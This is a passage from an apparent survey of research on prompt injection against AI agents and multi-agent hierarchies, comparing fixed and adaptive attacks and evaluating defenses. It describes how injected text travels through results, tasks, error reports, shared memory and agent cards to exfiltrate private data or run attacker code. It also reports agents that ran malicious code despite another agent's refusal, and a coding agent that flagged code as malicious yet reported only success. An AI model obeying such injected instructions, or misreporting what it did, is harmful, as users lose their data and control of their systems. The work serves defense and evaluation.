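*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a similar gap for seven defenses, comparing the most successful fixed attack against each one with the most successful adaptive attack. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average ASR was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had done well against the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacks had ASRs of up to 50% against them.

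However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks ran on 40 that the researchers had selected for being vulnerable, so some of the gap may come from the choice of cases. A cleaner test would run the fixed attacks on the same 40.

The researchers attribute the failures to the fact that most of these defenses judge whether incoming text looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker controls that text. An attacker can reword a command as a statement or present it as part of a routine procedure without changing its aim. The researchers propose checking instead whether the agent's next action serves the user's request, which stays the same however the attacker words the injection.

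Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested how often attacks succeed when the attacker gets more than one round. In their benchmark, a language model attacks an agent in 21 scenarios. The attacker sees the agent's earlier responses, while the agent starts each round afresh. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0% to 1% when only the first round counted. Over 15 rounds, it was 8.3% to 19.0% according to the ICML conference abstract, and 7.9% to 16.8% according to the July 2026 version.

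This result is weaker evidence that fixed sets overstate robustness than it may seem. The attacking model wrote the first-round texts for each scenario, so they were not a fixed set. Repetition could also explain much of the increase, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The attacks' low similarity to those in existing benchmarks is stronger evidence, with scores of 0.02 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning.

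Overall scores also hid large differences between scenarios. The attacker's overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were similar, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario it succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. A fixed set that omitted that scenario would miss Opus's worst weakness.

### Tasks that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new address for an account. In the second group, the user names the action but the details are in a file, as when the user asks the agent to pay a bill. In the third group, which they call action-open, the content determines the action itself. For example, a user might ask the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page.

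Action-open tasks were the hardest to protect. With no defense, the standard template succeeded in 87.5% of these cases on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups. PIGuard, DataFilter and Protect AI's detector seemed to close much of this gap when Ma and colleagues used the template. Under the adaptive attack, however, the attack success rate for action-open tasks rose to between 46% and 54% for all three defenses. PIGuard's rate was 54.2%, more than three times its 17.3% for fully specified tasks.

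When the user has told the agent to act on whatever it finds, an injected instruction can look like ordinary data. For example, an injected to-do item has the same form as the others on the list, so a filter that scans for suspicious commands has little to detect. An ASR averaged over all tasks can therefore make a system look safer than it is for users who delegate a lot.

### Defenses that held up better

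Some defenses have kept most of their protection under adaptive attack. *AttriGuard* tests whether the user's request or the outside content caused a proposed tool call. Before the call goes ahead, the defense reruns the agent on the same history, but with the outside content rewritten to weaken any commands in it. It allows the call if the agent still proposes much the same one, and otherwise blocks it.

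Fixed attacks had a success rate of zero against the AttriGuard defense on four models. An adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defense succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, while the rates for other defenses that had done well against fixed attacks ranged from 29.5% to 82.0%. AttriGuard had fairly modest overhead, losing about 3% in utility when not under attack and using about twice the usual number of tokens.

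AttriGuard's evaluation excludes tasks in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine the action the attacker wants the agent to take. The paper's example is a to-do list that an attacker can edit. The 6.6% figure therefore omits some of the tasks on which Ma and colleagues found filters weakest. The exclusion is reasonable for a defense that tries to separate the user's wishes from the attacker's, since the user has in effect authorized anything on the list. But a company whose employees make such requests would need another defense for them.

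RETA, the defense proposed in the task-alignment study, trains the agent to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. Six adaptive attacks against it each had an ASR below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. Adaptive attacks against the same team's later method, described in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had an ASR of 0% to 10% on three models. Defenses that limit an agent's actions from outside the model also held up fairly well in Ma and colleagues' tests, though some greatly reduced the agent's usefulness.

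These results show that adaptive attacks do not defeat every defense. Fixed attacks overstated AttriGuard's robustness by only a few percentage points, but they overstated the robustness of some competitors by most of the possible range. A buyer who saw only the fixed scores could not have known which defenses had the large errors.

The developers of AttriGuard, RETA and PIPETTE tested their own defenses and may have missed attacks that an outsider would find. Ma and colleagues point to a precedent in image recognition, where researchers broke thirteen defenses whose developers had tested them against adaptive attacks.

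The gap can also be small because the model is robust. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AgentDojo's template broke 4 of 97 cases, and Damianakis and Psounis broke only 6 with up to 529 tries per case. Their attacker ran on Qwen3.6-35B, a much weaker model than the best available. Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger attacking model could break scenarios in which weaker ones had failed completely, so a better-equipped attacker may break more than two extra cases.

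### What fixed sets are good for

A fixed set can prove that a system is vulnerable. If a known text works, it doesn't matter how the tester chose it. A fixed set also takes fewer runs of the agent than a search. Trying one template on each of the 949 AgentDojo cases takes 949 runs, while the full catalog search by Damianakis and Psounis took 305,400.

Fixed sets take few resources to run, which makes them useful for regression tests, in which developers check after every update that old attacks still fail. Because the texts stay the same, a change in the score comes from the system or from chance, and repeated runs can help distinguish the two. In an adaptive test, the score can also change because the attacker found a good idea earlier or later than last time.

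Fixed sets also let testers compare models without organizing a new attack on each. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a competition and replayed them on 15 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Against one of those two, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such comparisons become unreliable if one developer has trained on the attack texts and another has not.

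Many real attackers will copy injection text they find online. Nasr and colleagues defeated detectors with their own attacks but still consider them worth having for this reason. A fixed set of public attacks fairly tests protection against these attackers.

### Turning adaptive attacks into a larger fixed set

If old templates are too weak, testers could collect successful adaptive attacks and use those as the new fixed set. The IPI Arena is the largest public effort to do this. In the first competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final response to the user.

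Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with attackers succeeding in 0.5% of attempts. But over about 12,000 attempts, they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results, or 35%.

Dziemian and colleagues built their replay set from up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Since few attacks succeeded against robust models, most of the set came from attacks on weaker ones. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks (1.6%) had succeeded against Opus 4.5.

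Attacks transfer unevenly between models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, never succeeded on Opus and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the whole set on Opus, 2.5% of the attacks succeeded. A robust model can have a low attack success rate like this mainly because most of the attacks in the set were too weak to test it.

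Only somewhat more than half of the attacks succeeded again when replayed, even on the robust Claude and GPT models they had originally broken. Some decline is likely even if the model has not changed, because choosing attacks that succeeded once favors lucky attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the harvested attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models. This is a good use of the data, but if a laboratory trains on those attacks, replaying them no longer shows how its model handles new ones. Dziemian and colleagues therefore planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, the competition had run six times by August 2026.

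Damianakis and Psounis show that a tester can reuse a benchmark's tasks and scoring without reusing its attacks. They discarded the competition's attack texts and had automated attackers write new ones for the same 41 scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Their catalog search broke 14 scenarios, and two attackers trained in advance broke 15 and 16. The catalog search broke two scenarios that neither trained attacker did. They did not replay the old texts on this model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a replay would have missed.

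Automated attacks produce large collections more cheaply than competitions, but the collections can be repetitive. More than 99% of the successful texts from one trained attacker, Climbing the Hill, used a claim of authority. The attacker broke about twice as many AgentDojo cases as the catalog search, but it used 21 of the catalog's techniques while the search used 31.

A collection may cover a technique poorly even when it includes it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 tries. When the attacker was limited to a single technique, the model resisted in only 36%.

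Repetition may also weaken defenses that developers train on such collections. He and colleagues ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful texts, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested each copy with three attacks that were not used in its training. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B and used two training methods for each model. The table gives the ASR of the most successful of the three.

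| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's texts | Trained on PISmith's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behavior | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct behavior | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons. But each percentage comes from only 40 cases. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the team picked these cases because simple attacks had already broken them. The counts in the first row are 19 and 11, and those in the other rows differ by only one or two cases. For Llama, the two collections were almost the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 texts. The experiment shows that a larger collection does not always train a better defense,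 but it is weak evidence that more attacks make a defense worse.

In the task-alignment study, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, adding automatically generated attacks to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. The added attacks had clustered around two templates.

He et al. also checked for repetition directly. They used a language model to describe how each successful text worked, reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies, and measured how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. If the attackers had kept finding new strategies, this score should have risen as the collections grew. For RL-Hammer it leveled off at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith it stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE rewards an attacker for successful texts that earlier strategies do not explain,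 and its score reached about 0.60.

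## Where an attacker can act in a hierarchy

Most of the attacks described so far target a single agent and differ mainly in their wording. In a hierarchy, the attacker can also choose which agent reads the injected text first and which agent should act on it. The text can travel between agents in several kinds of message, and agents may trust some of these more than a web page or an email.

### Six channels

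Delegation adds at least six channels through which one agent can influence another.

| Channel | Who writes to it | Who relies on it | How an outsider can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Subagent | Its parent | By planting text in anything the subagent reads |
| Tasks | Parent | Subagent, which treats the task as a user's request | By getting text into a result that the parent then uses in a task |
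| Choice of agent | Orchestrator | The user, who expects a suitable agent to do the work | By planting text that makes another agent seem necessary |
| Error reports and retries | Subagents and their tools | Orchestrator, when it decides what to try next | By planting text that looks like an error |
| Shared memory | Any agent or program that can save to it | Every agent that reads it later | Through an agent that saves outside text, or by gaining access to the memory |
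| Agent descriptions | Each agent's developer | Orchestrator, when it chooses an agent | By adding an agent to the directory, if outsiders can |

In the applicant example, the injected instruction goes up to the orchestrator in a result and down to the notification agent in a task. Naik and colleagues used the same two channels for a more ambitious attack. Their database has a public table and a private one with employees' Social Security numbers. The software lets the database agent read the private table only if the user has permission.

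The attacker has no permission to read the private data, so they plant text in the public table. When a privileged user asks a routine question about an employee, the database agent reads the planted text, fetches the private data and returns it with an instruction to send it on. The orchestrator then has the notification agent email the data to the attacker. Four of the five models tested leaked data in at least one version of this attack.

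An attacker can also try to change which agent gets a task. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that sends compliance-sensitive work to a coding agent, which lacks the compliance agent's safeguards.

Shared memory can include the record of a session, which agents consult to see what has happened. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in how Google's Agent Development Kit used this record. An attacker who could insert events into the record could forge the confirmation that some tools require before they run. The software did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent running it, or whether the confirmation matched the original request. The attacker needed write access to the record, which a stranger may not have.

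In systems where the orchestrator picks subagents from a directory, the agents' descriptions affect which ones it picks. Each agent has a card with its name and a description of its abilities. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave GPT-4o and a Gemini model 106 requests to book plane tickets and a list of cards that included two versions of the same ticketing agent. When one version's description was more positive in tone, the models chose it about 98% of the time. When one card repeated the same description three times, they chose it 89.6% of the time.

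This small study covered only one kind of task, but it suggests that a card's wording can matter even when the agents' abilities are the same. A company that lists only its own agents prevents strangers from using this channel, but a supplier whose agent it installs could still use it.

### Counting the routes

The attacker's options in the three-agent example are few enough to count. Suppose that outside text can enter through any of the three agents: the database agent reads it in a database record, the orchestrator in a document pasted into the user's request, and the notification agent in a Slack reply. The attacker may want any of three actions: a database query, an email or a Slack message. If the text can pass through the orchestrator at most once, there are 12 combinations of entry point, route and action.

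| Where the text enters | Database query | Email | Slack message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database record | Direct, or up to the orchestrator and back | Through the orchestrator | Through the orchestrator |
| Pasted document | From the orchestrator down | From the orchestrator down | From the orchestrator down |
| Slack reply | Through the orchestrator | Direct, or up to the orchestrator and back | Direct, or up to the orchestrator and back |

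Even when the database agent already has the query tool, an attacker can benefit from sending text up to the orchestrator and back, because the text can return with the authority of a user's request instead of a tool result.

A fixed injection set written for one agent assumes that the agent reading the text also has the tool the injection targets. If a developer runs such a set on each agent separately, it covers the three direct combinations but not the other nine. In the system that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, the notification agent can only send messages, so there are no Slack replies to read. That leaves seven combinations, and the set covers one of them.

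The attacker can also make text sent up to the orchestrator look like an ordinary result or an error report. Six of the 12 combinations include a hop up to the orchestrator, so counting both forms raises the total to 18. Some goals also require two actions, such as the query and the email in the attack by Naik and colleagues.

These counts don't measure how likely each combination is to work, and results for one action can be a poor guide to another. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the private data in the tests by Naik and colleagues, so a test that only tried email would have given it a perfect score. But they also tested a smaller system without a notification agent, where the attacker's goal was to have the private data copied into the public table. There, Sonnet 4 complied about once in every 78 queries with the smallest database, and once in 450 or 500 with the larger ones.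 Naik and colleagues suggest that its training may have made it wary of suspicious email addresses.

Developers can also replay a single-agent injection set on a whole hierarchy. MultiAgentDojo does this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. The office work environment, for example, has separate agents for email, calendar and files. Some injections then have to pass between agents to succeed, so the replay covers some of the longer routes. But MultiAgentDojo reuses the single-agent injection texts without rewriting them to pass between agents.

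With no defense besides the models' own training, the attack success rate over 949 cases was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks and does not show that GPT-5.5 would resist stronger, adaptive ones.

### A false error report

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows what an injection set built for a single agent can miss. It distinguishes the data that agents return from the metadata that coordinates their work, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator is supposed to act on metadata, for example by looking for another way to do the job when a subagent reports a problem.

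In the basic attack, the user asks the system to open a file or web page that the attacker has written. The file or page contains a false error message, which the subagent reading it reports as real. To fix the supposed error, the orchestrator has another agent run code that the attacker supplied, which can give the attacker control of the user's computer. This is a confused deputy attack, the computer security term for tricking a program into misusing its authority.

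Triedman and colleagues tested five orchestrators from three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. They report that a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the orchestrator. The true range may be higher, because their model-by-model figures for the three AutoGen orchestrators average 67% to 77%. The attack also worked in 27% to 36% of AutoGen runs when the page's message appeared only as an image, which a text filter would miss.

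Injection templates from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time on the same systems. A developer who tested only with those templates would have thought the systems almost immune. Part of the difference may be that Triedman and colleagues wrote their attack for systems of this kind, while the older templates were more general.

The models' responses to users also did not reliably predict how the systems would respond to an attack. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user directly asked for it, but systems using GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of cases, depending on the orchestrator, when the request arrived through a false error on a web page.

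Some attacks succeeded after a subagent had refused. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a warning not to run it, and the agent that runs code ran it anyway. In another run, the user asked only about a harmless file, but the system explored the rest of the folder, found a malicious file and ran it. Triedman and colleagues describe these as individual cases and don't say how often they happened.

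### A public agent that could call a restricted one

Agents can also influence each other through links that nobody designed as delegation. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes one in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit. Anyone could propose a change to the code, and a triage agent with few tools would label and comment on the proposal. A review agent with broader access responded only to comments from trusted project members.

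The triage agent, however, posted its comments from an account with trusted collaborator status. If text in an outsider's proposal made the triage agent post a comment calling the review agent, the comment would pass the check on the commenter's status.

Lisichkin, of the security company Pillar, demonstrated this in a test copy of the setup. The triage agent ignored his first attempts because it was following the project's rules for contributions. He then rewrote the text so that calling the review agent looked like a step those rules required, and the triage agent called it. A fixed set containing only his first attempts would have missed the weakness.

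The review agent's settings did not limit its tools, so it could run commands and reveal the access token it was using. An attacker with this token could not change the code, but could edit other people's comments and approve changes as the repository's bot. They could have faked a record of review for a malicious change, hoping a maintainer would accept the change.

Soon afterward, the project added two more agents with a similar flaw. An analysis agent read problem reports from the public, and a repair agent wrote fixes when a trusted member asked for them. An outsider could make the analysis agent ask for a fix, and the repair agent had Google Cloud credentials that an attacker could steal.

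Google had fixed both problems by July 21, 2026. It considered the impact limited because in the first case a maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious change, and in the second an internal review would have come before any code reached the codebase. Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent being used to attack another in a production system. The agents were in production, but he ran the full attack only in his test setup and does not report that anyone used it against Google.

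The triage agent was not the review agent's parent, so a diagram of the hierarchy would not have shown this route. Any place where one agent can write and another responds automatically, such as a comment thread or a queue of support tickets, can serve as a channel.

### Fourteen attack vectors

Paul and Nandy tested a broader range of channels on a system that analyzes financial documents. Its orchestrator coordinates five agents for retrieval, coding, analysis, compliance and output. The researchers defined 14 attack vectors, each a way of attacking through a particular channel, and prepared 50 attack texts for each. They revised any text that failed against the agents' standing instructions. They ran every vector on three models and report the highest rate of the three.

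They then tested four defenses. Message signing gives each message between agents a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin. Sanitization checks the format, length and content of messages entering or leaving an agent. Privilege scoping limits each agent to the tools for its role. Anomaly detection uses a separate monitoring agent to look for unusual communication. The table gives the share of attacks that made an agent act outside its intended scope.

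| Defense | User input (3 vectors) | Tool outputs (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator's coordination (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With sanitization | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With privilege scoping | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

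Attacks through tool outputs, which single agents also read, succeeded most often. Attacks through channels that exist only because of delegation succeeded almost as often, and a single-agent test would have left those channels out.

According to Paul and Nandy, the four defenses together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 4.2% does not match the last row of the table, which averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of vectors. A bigger limitation is that they tested the defenses with the same texts they had used on the undefended system. They had adapted those texts to the standing instructions but not to the four defenses, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better.

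The result for message signing is also hard to explain. A signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. A hijacked agent can still sign its own messages, so signing alone should not stop it from passing on an injected instruction. Paul and Nandy attribute the fall from 31% to 2.8% partly to attackers being unable to forge a signature through injected text, but that helps only if the attack involves forgery. The record of origin could help more if the receiving agent uses it to decide what to trust.

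### Do more agents mean more exposure?

Adding agents can increase the number of routes without necessarily making a system more exposed. If one agent did all the work in the applicant example, with the same three entry points and three actions, there would be nine routes, all direct. The hierarchy has 12 routes, three of them direct. Splitting up the work adds three routes and makes six others longer, so the effect on exposure depends on how often injected instructions survive the extra hops.

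Naik and colleagues added a report agent and a scheduling agent to their hierarchy and repeated the same attacks. Success rates showed no clear trend across models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacks succeeded less than half as often as before. The rate for GPT-4.1-mini barely changed, and the rate for GPT-4.1 rose or fell depending on the size of the database. The attacks did not use the new agents, so the experiment measured only how uninvolved agents affect an existing attack route. An attacker who used the new agents as entry points or targets might get different results.

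One argument for hierarchies is that each agent can have narrower permissions than a single agent that does everything. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. If software enforces the limits, they don't depend on a model's judgment. In Paul and Nandy's tests, privilege scoping stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, because the software would refuse the call even if the attacker fully controlled the agent.

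But privilege scoping alone left the success rate for messages between agents at 31%. An attacker can often reach their goal by having each agent use the tools it is supposed to have. When the applicant data leaks, the database agent runs a query and the notification agent sends an email, and neither exceeds its permissions. The access control in the study by Naik and colleagues also worked as designed, since the user whose request triggered the attack was entitled to see the private table. Permissions determined what the agents could do for that user, but the models had to judge whether the user had asked them to send the data to a stranger.

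The protection permissions give also depends on how they are configured. Google's triage agent had few tools, but its account had enough status to call the review agent. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports a different problem on Google's AI platform, where one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. That attacker needed edit permission, which a stranger would not normally have. In August 2026, Google urged developers using its Agent Development Kit to move beyond "soft system prompts" to stronger controls, such as cryptographic signatures for database writes.

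Software can also keep subagents from knowing about one another, but this protects the system only if the orchestrator judges requests correctly, because the orchestrator knows about all the subagents and can make the connection for the attacker. The sample attack texts that Naik and colleagues give ask only for the data to go to an email address, without mentioning a notification agent. The orchestrator finds the agent that can send it.

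Hierarchies also offer more places to check messages, and Naik and colleagues recommend a monitor or filter at every step. Software can enforce some checks with fixed rules, such as which agents may contact each other or what format a reply must have. Detecting unwanted instructions in text usually requires a model, and adaptive attackers have beaten many such detectors. Paul and Nandy put both kinds of check at every agent boundary, but sanitization alone did not reduce the success of injections in messages between agents.

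Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. The classifier that Paul and Nandy used wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. Their example workflow has 15 messages between agents. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 29% of harmless runs would have at least one false alarm.

The result of a check also has to reach a person or agent that can stop the work. In several of the CrewAI runs that Triedman and colleagues observed, the coding agent identified the attacker's code as malicious and wrote warnings into it. But it reported only success to the orchestrator, which then instructed it to run the code.

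## Whether an injected instruction survives the agents in between

In the three-agent hierarchy that handles job applications, nine of the attacker's 12 routes include at least one hop. At each hop, an agent writes a new message based on what it has read. It may copy the injected instruction, reword it, leave it out or report it as suspicious. Experiments so far suggest that this rewriting stops most attacks written for a single agent, but far fewer of those written for the whole route.

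### What counts as survival

An injected instruction survives a hop if the next agent receives text that still causes the attacker's action, whether or not the wording has changed. Suppose a job applicant plants an instruction to email all the applicant data to an outside address. The instruction survives if the database agent tells the orchestrator in its own words that the data also has to go to that address. It does not survive if the database agent quotes it in full but warns that it looks like an attack, and the orchestrator therefore ignores it.

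Some details of an injected instruction have to arrive intact. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the attacker's exact address. If an agent had miscopied the address and sent Social Security numbers to a stranger, the attack would have counted as a failure.

Comparing texts is a poor way to measure whether an injected instruction survives. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) scored how closely the meaning of each agent's output matched the attacker's instruction. Such a score can show where the instruction is diluted, but a warning that quotes the instruction could score higher than a paraphrase that still leads to the attacker's action. For their main results, they checked whether that action took place.

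### Multiplying survival rates

Let s₁ be the share of injections that survive the first hop, s₂ the share of those survivors that also survive the second, and so on. Over n hops, the attack succeeds with probability

P = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

If an injected instruction has a 0.5 chance of surviving each of five hops, about 3% of attacks succeed, compared with about 59% if the chance is 0.9. These rates are illustrative, but they show how much an attacker can gain by writing instructions that are more likely to survive each hop.

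The formula is exact only if each rate is measured only on injections that survived the earlier hops. A developer who tests each agent separately with fresh injections gets different rates, and multiplying those can give a badly wrong answer. Survival at one hop is often correlated with survival at the next, especially if all the agents run the same model. If one copy of the model treats a text as a legitimate instruction, the next copy probably will too.

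For example, suppose half of the injections have a 0.9 chance of surviving any hop and the other half have a 0.1 chance. Each agent, tested separately, passes on 50% of them. Multiplying the five pass rates gives an estimate of 3% surviving five hops, but the true figure is about 30%, and nearly all the survivors come from the first half. An attacker who identifies the texts in that half can use only those, which raises the figure to 59%.

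Success at one agent can also be negatively correlated with success at the next. A forceful command might work on the database agent, but the orchestrator might be more likely to reject it if it arrives unchanged. Multiplying separately measured success rates then gives too high an estimate. The multiplication also assumes a single route, so it can underestimate how often attacks succeed in systems where several agents can pass on the same instruction.

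### Pop-ups that stopped at the browser agent

Liang and colleagues began with two existing attacks on single agents. One was Crescendo, a jailbreak that approaches its goal gradually over a conversation, and the other shows malicious pop-ups to agents that read a screen. The attacks succeeded in 37% to 77% of cases against single agents running three different models. Neither attack succeeded against three multi-agent frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL) running the same models.

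In LangManus, where messages travel roughly in a chain, the pop-up's instruction reached the browser agent, which reads web pages, but not the agents further along. A pop-up that only tells the agent reading it what to do gives that agent little reason to pass anything on.

The fall to zero probably overstates how much the other agents protected the system, because the definition of failure also changed. A single agent failed the test if it clicked on a pop-up or produced incorrect output, whereas a multi-agent system failed only if it carried out a harmful action, such as deleting a file. The comparison doesn't show how often the single agents would have deleted a file, or how often the browser agents in the larger systems clicked on a pop-up.

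### An attack planned around the route

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack for multi-agent systems. The attacker infers which agents a system contains and how they connect, then chooses a route from an agent that reads outside content to one with powerful tools. Finally, the attacker tailors the message to the role of each agent along the route, so that passing it on looks like ordinary work.

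The attacker doesn't initially know the system's structure and can't see the messages between its agents, but can send requests through the public interface and read the final answers. This was enough to reconstruct the structure almost completely, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1 across 15 combinations of framework and layout. Anyone could get this access to a public service or an open-source program, but a job applicant who can only write to a company's database would have to guess the structure or learn it some other way.

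The tests covered the same three frameworks, five layouts and three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The user asked the system to summarize a web page or explain a code repository. The attacker targeted an agent that could run commands and change files but communicated only with other agents. The attacker's goal was to make this agent do something harmless but irrelevant, such as running a diagnostic command, or something harmful, such as deleting files. Over 9,000 runs, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 40% to 78%, depending on the model, layout, framework and goal.

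Liang and colleagues also measured how often the entry agent, the first to read the injected text, passed the instruction on. The figures below are their results averaged over frameworks and layouts.

| Model | Attacker's goal | Entry agent passes on the instruction | Target agent carries it out | Share that succeeds after the entry agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Harmless | 69% | 53% | 78% |
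| GPT-4o | Harmful | 65% | 46% | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Harmless | 87% | 70% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Harmful | 83% | 62% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harmless | 77% | 61% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harmful | 73% | 53% | 72% |

The last column divides the fourth by the third, which assumes that both describe the same runs. On average, the entry agent stopped about 24% of the injections, and the later agents together stopped about 24% of the rest. In Liang and colleagues' LangManus example, the supervisor, planner and file manager all have to cooperate after the browser agent. If three later agents were typical, each would have let through about 91% of the injections that reached it.

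Harmful instructions survived less often than harmless ones, probably because later agents sometimes recognized and refused them. Survival also depended on how the agents were connected. The average ASR was 64% in a star, where one central agent connects all the others, 61% in a tree, 57% in a ring, 54% in a chain and 51% in a mesh, where many agents contact one another directly. Liang and colleagues suggest that central agents relay instructions with little loss, while chains and meshes give more opportunities to dilute or filter them. The popular design of an orchestrator with subagents forms a star or a tree, the two layouts with the highest average ASR.

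### What the attacker gains from knowing the structure

To find out which parts of the attack mattered, Liang and colleagues removed them one at a time. In the first test, the attacker knew nothing about the structure and had the entry agent spread the message as widely as possible. The ASR for harmful goals fell from 40–72% to 8% or less in most configurations. For harmless goals, it fell from 42–78% to 14–24% in most cases.

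This comparison is more informative than the one with the pop-ups because the criterion for success stays the same. It shows that most of the planned attack's advantage is real. It also shows that an attacker who doesn't know the structure can sometimes succeed, so a score of zero with older attacks is a poor estimate of the risk. However, such an attacker also can't fit the message to each agent's role, so the test doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the route and how much from the wording.

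In the second test, the attacker knew the structure but always took the shortest route. This made little difference in trees, chains and rings, where there is often only one route. But it reduced the ASR by 12 to 30 percentage points in stars and by 16 to 34 in meshes. In one mesh, the shortest route had three hops, while the attack's usual method chose a route with six.

According to the product formula, extra hops can only reduce the chance of success. Liang and colleagues attribute the longer route's advantage to agents exchanging messages over several rounds, which lets the attacker's influence on them accumulate. An agent that receives the same false claim from two other agents may be more likely to act on it than one that receives it once. The number of hops between an outsider and a powerful tool is therefore an unreliable measure of safety.

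### Two open-source applications

Liang and colleagues also attacked two popular applications on their own computers. GPT Researcher uses eight agents to help with research, and TradingAgents uses 12 to analyze financial trades. They wrote ten scenarios for each and allowed up to ten rounds of revision per scenario. The attack succeeded in 17 of the 20 scenarios, after four rounds on average.

This 85% is the share of scenarios in which at least one version of the text worked, so it isn't comparable with the 40% to 78% in the main experiments, which are averages over repeated runs.

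The three failures show how a system can stop an instruction without any agent recognizing it. In two of them, the injected text ended up in saved files that no agent read again, so it could do further harm only if a person later reused those files. In the third, the attacker could write only to a channel that carried mostly share prices and other market figures. The software turned the channel's contents into a table of numbers, which left little room for an instruction.

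### A defense that tracks trust

Liang and colleagues built a prototype defense called T-Guard. It compares the input an entry agent received with what the agent reported, and a mismatch lowers the trust scores of that agent and of others that may have relied on it. T-Guard then restricts low-scoring agents' risky actions, such as changing important files or contacting other agents. In tests on Magentic-One with GPT-4o, it reduced the average attack success rate from 48.4% to 5.2%. The check on entry agents wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless instructions.

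T-Guard stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Liang and colleagues say it blocked 94.8% of attacks, but that figure is the share of all attacks that failed while T-Guard was running, and more than half of all attacks had also failed without it.

They also tested T-Guard only with the attack they had already built, so the 5.2% is a fixed-set result. T-Guard calculates trust with the same model of how influence spreads that the attack uses to choose routes. An attacker who knew this might be able to look for routes where trust stays high.

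### Rewording that hides intent

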